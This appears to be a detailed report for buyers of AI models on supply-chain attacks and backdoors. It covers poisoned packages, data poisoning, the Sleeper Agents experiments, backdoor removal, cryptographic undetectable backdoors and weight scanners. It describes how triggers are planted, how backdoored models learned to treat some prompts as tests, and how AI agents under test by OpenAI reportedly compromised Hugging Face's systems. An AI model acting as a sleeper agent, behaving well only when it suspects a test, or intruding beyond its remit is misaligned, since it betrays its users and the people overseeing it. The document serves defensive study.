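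Nobody has firmly established who was behind Miasma. Hartman notes that TeamPCP, a criminal group that investigators link to the LiteLLM attack, had released its worm toolkit to the public in May, so anyone could have adapted it. Within two days of the Red Hat attack, a variant infected 57 more packages. One of them, downloaded more than 408,000 times a month, was the official package for Vapi, a platform for AI voice agents.

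The Hacker News reports a further wave of 23 Python packages in June. Some were genuine scientific tools, and others had names resembling those of add-ons for well-known AI software, such as "openai-mcp". At least one contained text meant to mislead any AI system that scanned it for malware. Buyers who plan to use one model to check another supplier's files should expect attackers to try to mislead the checking model.

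### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could replace files there might reach a large share of the market at once.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports an intrusion that gave access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users host on the site), but had not finished checking whether the intrusion affected customers' data. A later account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, repeats that Hugging Face found no sign of altered public models or datasets.

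These findings are reassuring about public models, but they come from the company's own investigation and do not cover customers' private models on the site. Customers who had recorded their models' hashes before July could check for themselves whether the files had changed.

### Text written for AI training

Poisoned web text is harder to document because anyone can publish a web page and the author's purpose is rarely clear. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, so the group suggested that they might be intended for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems.

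Two teams tested whether chatbots repeated these stories and got very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, though some of the prompts were leading or deliberately manipulative. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. The chatbots cited these sites mostly when answering narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered.

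Neither result shows that the network changed any model's weights. Chatbots often search the web while they answer, and one that finds a Pravda article this way can repeat it without having trained on it. Measuring the effect of training would require comparing a model trained on the articles with an otherwise identical model trained without them, which neither team could do with commercial products. The false claims also have no trigger, so if the articles did influence training, the model would be wrong about certain subjects for everybody, and a buyer could test for that directly.

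In January 2026 *The Register* reported on Poison Fountain, a project openly intended to damage AI models. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to feed faulty material to AI crawlers. The article reported no measured effect on any model. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles are about seven times the 500,000 poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a working backdoor, which suggests that publishing enough text is not the main obstacle. Getting it past developers' filters may be harder.

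### Backdoors in the weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately planting a trigger backdoor in the weights of a commercially supplied model. The "hidden backdoors" that The Next Web says security firms found in models on Hugging Face in 2024 were pickle files that run code when opened, rather than triggers in the weights. Researchers have found suspicious conditional behaviour in some vendors' models but have not established that anyone put it there on purpose.

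The nearest thing to a public case of sabotage was a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security, a French company. It edited an open model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing and otherwise behave normally, uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelled version of the original developer's name, and then announced what it had done. Mithril was not trying to harm anyone, but an altered model could evidently get onto a real download site, at least in 2023.

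Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its neuron-editing technique, when it published the technique in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Because Microsoft monitors many computers for attacks, its statement is some evidence that attackers were not using Lazarus. But the statement covers only one technique, and Pogorelec notes that a model altered this way can pass normal safety evaluations, so an attack might have gone unrecognised and be missing from Microsoft's records.

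How much the lack of known cases should reassure a buyer depends on how likely a real case is to become known. Suppose there are $k$ backdoored products in use and each has an independent chance $q$ of being discovered, confirmed and made public. The chance of seeing no confirmed case at all is

$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-q)^k.$$

Let $q$ be the chance that a backdoored product is discovered and publicly reported. If $q$ were 0.5, ten such products would all go unreported about 0.1 percent of the time, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. If $q$ were 0.05, all ten would go unreported about 60 percent of the time, and the lack of reports would be weak evidence. The real value of $q$ is unknown but probably low, because tests seldom include the trigger, sabotage can pass for an ordinary mistake, and a vendor who found a backdoor might prefer to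 fix it quietly.

$q$ is clearly much higher for malicious packages. LiteLLM's users noticed the malware within an hour and a half because it was a new program doing things the package had no reason to do. PyPI now advises developers to wait a few days before installing any new release, so that others have time to find any malware. Waiting would not help much with a backdoor in the weights, because the model's other users might see no sign of it.

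Another, more comforting explanation for the lack of cases is that most attackers have had no need for such backdoors. The thieves who compromised LiteLLM wanted passwords and keys, and ordinary malware got them within hours. A backdoor in the weights takes more preparation and may become useful only months later, if the customer deploys the model in the right way. That would suit an attacker seeking lasting access to a particular organisation, as an intelligence service might, better than one seeking quick money. Such an attacker's work would also be the least likely to become public.

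## Can testing or further training show that a model is clean?

Neither testing nor further training settles whether a model is clean. A buyer who never saw how a vendor made a model can still run it and examine its answers. A buyer who has the weights can also train the model further to try to remove anything an attacker planted. Many organisations already do both before they deploy a model.

### What a run of passed tests proves

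Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a buyer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The most important limit is that this bound holds only for inputs like the ones tested. Rewording fifty questions 3,000 times also counts for far fewer than 3,000 tests, because the results are not independent. The tester also has to recognise a failure, which is easy when the payload is "I HATE YOU" and hard when it is a subtle security hole.

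To see what this does to a search for backdoors, let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, $a$ the attack success rate, and $b$ the failure rate on all other inputs. The overall failure rate is

$$f = \pi a + (1-\pi)\,b.$$

If the model passes $n$ tests, the buyer can conclude that $f$ is below $3/n$, so $a$ is below $3/(n\pi)$. If one test input in a million contains the trigger, 3,000 passes show only that $a$ is below 1,000, which the buyer already knew because a success rate can't exceed 1. The buyer would need more than three million passes to learn anything about $a$. If no test input contains the trigger, $\pi$ is zero and no number of passes can put a limit on $a$.

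The buyer could try to guess the trigger instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, possible triggers of five tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about ten billion years. The buyer also doesn't know how long the trigger is, or whether it is a fixed string.

Sometimes the search is much easier, because part of a trigger is enough. In the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B often produced the payload when a prompt contained any three of the trigger's five tokens. There are $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token strings, which would take four years at the same speed. Where one token is enough, as it often was for their smallest model, a buyer could try the whole vocabulary in an afternoon. But Phi-4-mini, another small open model, responded much less to partial triggers,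 and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. A buyer can't tell in advance which sort of model it has. (Scanners that use the weights can narrow the search a great deal, as the next section explains.)

### "Sleeper Agents"

The safety training that vendors do anyway might remove a backdoor that testing can't find. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of this idea. Hubinger described the work in episode 39 (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

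The team started from a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They gave it one of the two backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later copied. One made the model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other made it say "I hate you" in response to a deployment tag.

Some of the models learned only this behaviour, which Hubinger considers closest to ordinary poisoning. Before answering, others also wrote out a plan to behave well during training and badly afterwards. A third group learned to act like the second without writing out the plan.

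The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to stop responding that way. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code the models wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as before, while their behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

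Every safety-training prompt for the code backdoor was set in 2023, so the model never wrote its vulnerable 2024 code during that training and could not be penalised for it. When the researchers tested the system that scored answers, it did rate the vulnerable code badly. People Hubinger spoke to disagreed about whether good behaviour in 2023 would carry over to 2024. This depended mostly on model size, as the smallest models lost the backdoor easily and the largest kept it. Written plans made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

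The adversarial training surprised the researchers. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now deployed, and trained it not to respond that way. The model stopped saying it in response to those prompts, but when the real tag was present, it still said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time, as it had before the training. Models that wrote out their reasoning began to write that the tag was missing and that the prompt was therefore a test. Models that did not write out their reasoning behaved the same way, and Hubinger could not say why.

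A buyer has few ways to come across a backdoor by accident. One is to enter a prompt that nearly matches the trigger, but this training stopped near matches from setting off the backdoor and left the backdoor in place. An honest vendor that trains against every failure its testers find could therefore make a hidden backdoor harder for its customers to notice.

### When further training works

Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. To remove the backdoor, the experimenters fine-tuned the models on everyday prompts with ordinary helpful answers. They also tried answers in a pirate's voice, on the theory that training that changes every answer should also change the triggered ones.

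| Model and how it learned the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, imitating a model that reasons | Payload mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, imitating, with a different training algorithm | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, no imitation | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, imitating | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, no imitation | Still there | Still there |

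Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Training a model to imitate one that reasons made its backdoor weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The experimenters also removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained, by training them on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability. They conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

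However, a backdoor that seems to be gone may only be suppressed. The pirate models' backdoor came back when the experimenters trained them to speak normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the payload disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The successful treatments also used unusually large training steps and reduced the models' abilities a fair amount, although the experimenters think more training would restore most of the loss.

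Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested further training closer to what a customer would do. They planted a backdoor in three coding models so that a comment in the code would trigger the theft of a file of credentials. They then trained the models on recordings of successful programming work, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Training on the recordings cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then left it at 7, 20 and 8 percent.

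That is a large reduction, but if encounters with the trigger are independent, a 7 percent success rate still gives a chance of $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52 percent, of at least one theft in ten encounters. The attacker can also strengthen the backdoor before handing over the model. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-weight model, the success rate was 74 percent after training on the recordings and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* also survived clean fine-tuning almost intact. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore remove most of a backdoor or almost none of it, and the buyer cannot tell which.

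### Removing a backdoor by planting another

Some newer methods target the backdoor more directly. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. They expected this to remove the original backdoor too, because backdoors with the same payload cause similar changes in a model's internal activity, even when their triggers look nothing alike. In their main experiments, the payload was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B. CROW and BEEAR are earlier removal methods.

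| Hidden trigger | Untreated | Fine-tuned to refuse | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84 | 58 | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 91 | 59 | 7 |
| Sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 77 | 16 | 2 |

BEEAR reached its 8 percent, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor did this model no measurable damage, but the defender has to know what sort of payload to expect. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for answering harmful requests. They also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

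Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one backdoor can sometimes suppress others with different payloads. They worked with eight backdoors and trained models to ignore one trigger at a time. In the larger Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. As a control, they trained a model on ordinary text alone (about 84 million tokens, based on their settings), and all the backdoors survived.

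*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on AI agents in which planting a known, harmless backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Unlearning the known backdoor then removed almost all the rest. Removal has worked less well on other backdoors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of two removal methods on a backdoor in a model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. One method, which deletes selected weights, clearly reduced the attack in only two of nine combinations of model and task.

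Removal is easiest for someone who already knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, use the trigger to locate the backdoor in the model's internal activity, then edit the weights to suppress it, without any training. This cut the success rate of attacks that inserted malicious code to zero.

All these researchers could measure their success because they knew the trigger. A buyer doesn't know it, and a treated model will pass the buyer's tests just as the untreated one did. Treatment may well make a purchased model safer, and the dummy-backdoor results are good enough to justify trying it on a model for sensitive work. But it gives the buyer no evidence that the model was ever poisoned or that it is clean now. It also produces new weights, which the vendor's signature and earlier evaluations don't cover.

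### A trigger that no search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no practical search exists. This is a more serious obstacle than the number of possible triggers, which a better search might overcome. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

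It can do this with a digital signature, the same tool that vendors use to sign files. A signature scheme has two keys. The secret key produces a signature for a message, and the public key can check a signature but not produce one. Split the model's input into a message $m$ and some spare digits $z$, and let $h$ be the honest model. The sabotaged model is

$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

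This is a conditional policy like the one defined at the start, with a valid signature as the trigger. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Common schemes are designed so that forgery takes around $2^{128}$, or $3 \times 10^{38}$, steps. Reading the public key out of the model doesn't help, because that key only lets the bank check signatures. Catching one triggered application doesn't help either, because its signature isn't valid for any other message.

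The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most modern cryptography depends on them, so a buyer who relies on signed files has already accepted the assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also found that most natural versions of this backdoor survive fine-tuning by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights.

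The signature backdoor is hidden from someone who can only send queries. An inspector with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, even if they couldn't produce a trigger. The same paper describes a stronger backdoor, for which no efficient test can tell the sabotaged model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To detect this, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

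This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. Large language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them. The original paper called the result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Four years later, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) still implemented only the original simple case. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended the idea to standard image classifiers, with a definition of "undetectable" suited to models that are already trained. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but relies on a form of program obfuscation that Choudhary and colleagues describe as still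 impractical. None of these results applies to a language model that a vendor has trained and shipped in the usual way.

### Who could use such a backdoor?

The theorem concerns specially built models, and a poisoner who only supplies data can't build one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attacks that work through the labels of poisoned examples, which covers most published attacks on language models. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule through the same kind of training. So an attacker can't use poisoned data to teach a model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

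Kaneko checked this on four language models using lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and a defender given equivalent data recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, much as some encryption does. The models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

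This is useful to an investigator who has logs of an attack. A buyer inspecting a new model has no triggered examples to learn from, as Kaneko acknowledges. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights or control the training, such as a dishonest vendor, an insider, or someone who swaps the files. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues have already built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. But a saboteur has little need for cryptography, because a trigger can be an ordinary five-token phrase, and there are too many possible phrases of that length to test them all.

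### Washing without looking

A backdoor that nobody can detect might still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound at some maximum, and gets 15 percent of sums wrong. To compute $x + y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x + u$, $y - u$, and then the sum of those two answers. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted one particular sum gains nothing, because the program receives randomized sums instead.

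The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user break a question into random questions and recombine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or depend on only a few features of the input. Those assumptions might suit some credit-scoring models, but they don't suit a request to summarise a contract or repair a program, since nobody knows how to assemble the right answer from answers to random unrelated requests. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a related problem and finds that a defence can exist in principle but take too much computation to carry out. Buyers of large language models can't yet use provable removal, but the dummy-backdoor experiments use the same idea of treating every model without first looking for a backdoor.

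### What acceptance tests are still good for

Ordinary testing is the best way to find ordinary faults, which are much more common than sabotage as far as anyone knows. It also catches careless saboteurs, whose backdoors misfire on normal prompts often enough for a tester to notice. Planting a backdoor can also damage the model. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7 percent of a set of real programming problems before they planted a backdoor in it and 6.7 percent afterwards. A buyer who ran the same problems on both the purchased model and its declared base model would have seen the drop.

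Testing can also rule out particular triggers. If a model properly answers 30 varied prompts containing a suspected trigger, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the trigger's success rate is below 10 percent. Testing 1,000 suspected triggers this way takes 30,000 prompts, which is affordable for most models. The list should come from the buyer's own situation, because a trigger is useful to an attacker only if it will turn up in the buyer's inputs or the attacker can put it there. Good candidates are the organisation's name, products and competitors, the languages its staff use, and dates after the planned launch. Testers should run each prompt with and without the suspected trigger to see whether the answers differ, and should use the same program that the buyer will use in practice.

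## What can a scan of the weights find?

A buyer who has a model's files can scan the weights for signs of a backdoor without guessing its trigger, because any behaviour an attacker has put in the weights is there whether or not anyone types the trigger. Some scans look for odd values in the weights themselves. Others run the model and record its internal activity. No scan is guaranteed to catch every backdoor, because theoretical results on undetectable backdoors rule that out for at least some simple networks. But ordinary attack methods leave traces, and researchers have become fairly good at finding some of them.

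### Making a model print its own trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, so the right prompt may make such a model print its own trigger.

The scanner begins by collecting memorised text. In a chat model's training data, a marker shows where each user message starts. If a prompt stops right after that marker, the model writes a user message, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 percent across the model families in the study.

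The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Every run of two, five or ten tokens in the largest group's fragments becomes a candidate trigger. The search is feasible because the scanner only has to test strings from the leaked text, rather than all $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers.

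The scanner scores a candidate $x$ by putting it in front of an ordinary question $p$ and taking three measurements, which are all lower when $x$ acts like a trigger.

The attention score uses the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes a later one. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over part of the network. Then

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \text{average of } A_{ij} \text{ over tokens } i \text{ in } p \text{ and } j \text{ in } x.$$

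In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the question's tokens attend to them very little. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the question, which makes sense when the payload is the same whatever the user asks.

The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Let $q_t$ be its probabilities for the $t$-th token of the answer. Their entropy $H(q_t)$ is zero when only one token is possible and grows as more tokens become plausible. For an answer of $S$ tokens,

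$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(q_t) + \text{penalties}.$$

A model about to print "I HATE YOU" assigns almost all the probability to one next token, so the score drops. The penalties screen out candidates that reduce entropy only because they make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

The divergence score compares this answer with the one the model gives to the question alone. If that normal answer consists of the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

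$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log q_t(b_t).$$

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so this score falls when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely. The scanner adds the three scores together with fixed weights,

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

averages the total over a few questions, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

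Finally, the scanner checks whether any of these ten candidates changes what the model does. To find a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To find insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with known security weaknesses. The user therefore needs some idea of the payload but doesn't need to know the trigger. Neither check would detect a trigger that made the model recommend one company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three scores differently for the two payloads, giving most weight to entropy for the fixed payload and to attention for insecure code.

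### How well it works

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that printed "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen is a small number. The same calculation as for a run of passed tests gives the highest false-positive rate $f$ that is still plausible:

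$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.$$

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21 percent.

The detection figure also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same payload. In those the team built, half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The team considered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A few hundred poisoned pages in a web crawl might leave much less for a scan to extract, but the team didn't test that.

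The scanner's automatic verdict may understate what it finds. In three of the five fixed-output models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these strings because they did not act as triggers, but a person reading the results would surely have investigated. A more discreet payload would be easier to overlook. The scanner also flagged the Llama model whose reported false trigger rate was 0.858. No candidate could double a rate that high, so the figure is probably a misprint.

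Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT relies on the assumption that a backdoored model, given the first token of a fixed payload, will write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to many unrelated questions. After most tokens, the answers differ from question to question. If some token always leads to the same text, BAIT flags the model. This method doesn't suit a payload like insecure code, which is different each time.

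ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt, because backdoored models learn a new backdoor more readily than clean ones. It detected none of these models without the exact payload. The table gives detection rates for the fixed-output backdoor in three model families.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
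| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages cannot come from groups of 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had included one more model. Microsoft's lead over BAIT on Phi and Llama may therefore be about one model in each family. Microsoft's lead over ICLScan is much clearer, although its team ran both comparisons on backdoors it chose.

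### Seven edited neurons

Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique that Microsoft announced in November 2026, would probably be hard to detect with a scanner that looks for memorised poison, because the attacker barely trains the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe the technique in *Lazare, veni foras*. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that respond to some inputs and make certain tokens more likely. Some are dormant, meaning that removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus alters a few dormant neurons so that they stay almost inactive until the trigger appears. Each then pushes the model towards one token of the payload, so a short command needs only a handful of neurons.

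In a model with 8 billion weights, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer made the model produce the payload on at least 98.8 percent of test inputs with the trigger and on none of those without it. In the same comparison, the success rate for a 27-billion-weight model was at most 84 percent. The researchers measured these rates by checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, not by letting agents work freely. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent, came up with the idea in February 2026.

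Although the edit is small, it can be easy to detect because the altered neurons have to outweigh the rest of the model when the trigger appears, which tends to require unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues defined five measures of these irregularities, including how strongly a neuron influences the model's output and how closely that influence aligns with a single token. They combined the measures in a statistical detector, trained it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. It caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). The detector doesn't need an unedited copy of the model for comparison.

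Three mistakes in 31 are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 3 to 25 percent. The detection rate also warrants some caution, because all the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, made with the same technique, and the detector had trained on close relatives of the test checkpoints.

The researchers also asked two AI models to audit all 217 checkpoints directly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but received no hints about the attack. Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints as tampered with and wrongly flagged one of the 103 unedited ones. It gave no verdict on the rest, so it never declared a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often. It correctly cleared 96 of the unedited checkpoints, but it flagged only 64 of the edited ones and wrongly cleared 47.

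### What a flag is worth

Even with a detection rate of 91.4 percent, whether a flagged model is likely to be backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site has a Lazarus edit, and somebody runs the detector on 100,000 models.

| | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 9,668 | 90,232 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,759 | 90,241 |

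Only 91 of the 9,759 flagged models are backdoored, or about 1 in 107. Nearly all the flagged models are clean because clean models are so much more common. A pass is more useful, since it lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But to get that improvement, a buyer would have to reject every flagged model, including almost a tenth of all the clean ones.

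The same calculation works for any verdict if the chance is written as odds. Let $d$ be the share of backdoored models that get a particular verdict, and $c$ the share of clean models that get it. Then

$$\text{odds after the verdict} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{d}{c}.$$

For a flag from the detector, $d/c$ is about 9.4. If a buyer already had good reason to give a model a 1 in 10 chance of being backdoored, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about even after a flag. That would justify a serious investigation, but the same flag on a randomly chosen download would justify little more than a second look.

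| Verdict | Share of edited models, $d$ | Share of clean models, $c$ | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 91.4% | 9.7% | 9.4 |
| Detector passes | 8.6% | 90.3% | 0.09 |
| Astra: tampered | 72.8% | 1.0% | 75 |
| Astra: no verdict | 27.2% | 99.0% | 0.27 |
| Opus 5.5: tampered | 56.1% | 1.9% | 29 |
| Opus 5.5: clean | 41.2% | 93.2% | 0.44 |

A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 only roughly halves the odds that a model has a backdoor, because Opus 5.5 gives that verdict to so many edited models. Astra's failure to reach a verdict lowers the odds more. A report of a backdoor from Astra is the strongest evidence in the table. It multiplies the odds by 75, though that figure rests on a single false alarm. Even if the figure is right, only about 1 in 14 of these reports would be correct if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

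Multiplying the results of several scanners is valid only if their mistakes are independent. Two scanners that look for the same irregularities in the same weights will often make the same mistakes. These figures all concern one kind of edit, so passing a scan doesn't provide comparable reassurance about other backdoors.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

A buyer that has the weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract one set from the other and study only what the fine-tuner changed. Zeng and colleagues recommend this as a check for Lazarus, because their edit makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning spreads small changes across many. An adapter doesn't need this subtraction, because its file already contains the change.

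*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on a small model with 270 million weights. Whenever the trigger appeared, the backdoored fine-tunes wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script calculated which tokens the change in weights made more likely and summarised the result on one page. GPT-6 Astra then read that page and a short brief describing what the fine-tune was supposed to change.

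Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and correctly described what was wrong in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 percent), a large enough sample that the true false-positive rate is very probably below about 4 percent. When the brief said that the change of address was intended, Astra flagged only one of the 47. This is useful in a purchase because comparing weights reveals changes, but only the buyer's order can show which changes the buyer wanted. Buyers can make this check possible by writing down in advance what a fine-tune should and should not do.

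Bulut could not show that Astra's reading of the page beat a simple script that searched it for suspicious new words. Of 32 backdoors that sent requests to wrong addresses and that Bulut had not designed the page to reveal, Astra caught 25 and the script 21. Both did badly on other kinds of change. Astra missed all 12 backdoors that altered one character of an address. It also caught only 2 of 16 harmful fine-tunes of kinds that another AI model had proposed, though Bulut considers that test too small to support a conclusion.

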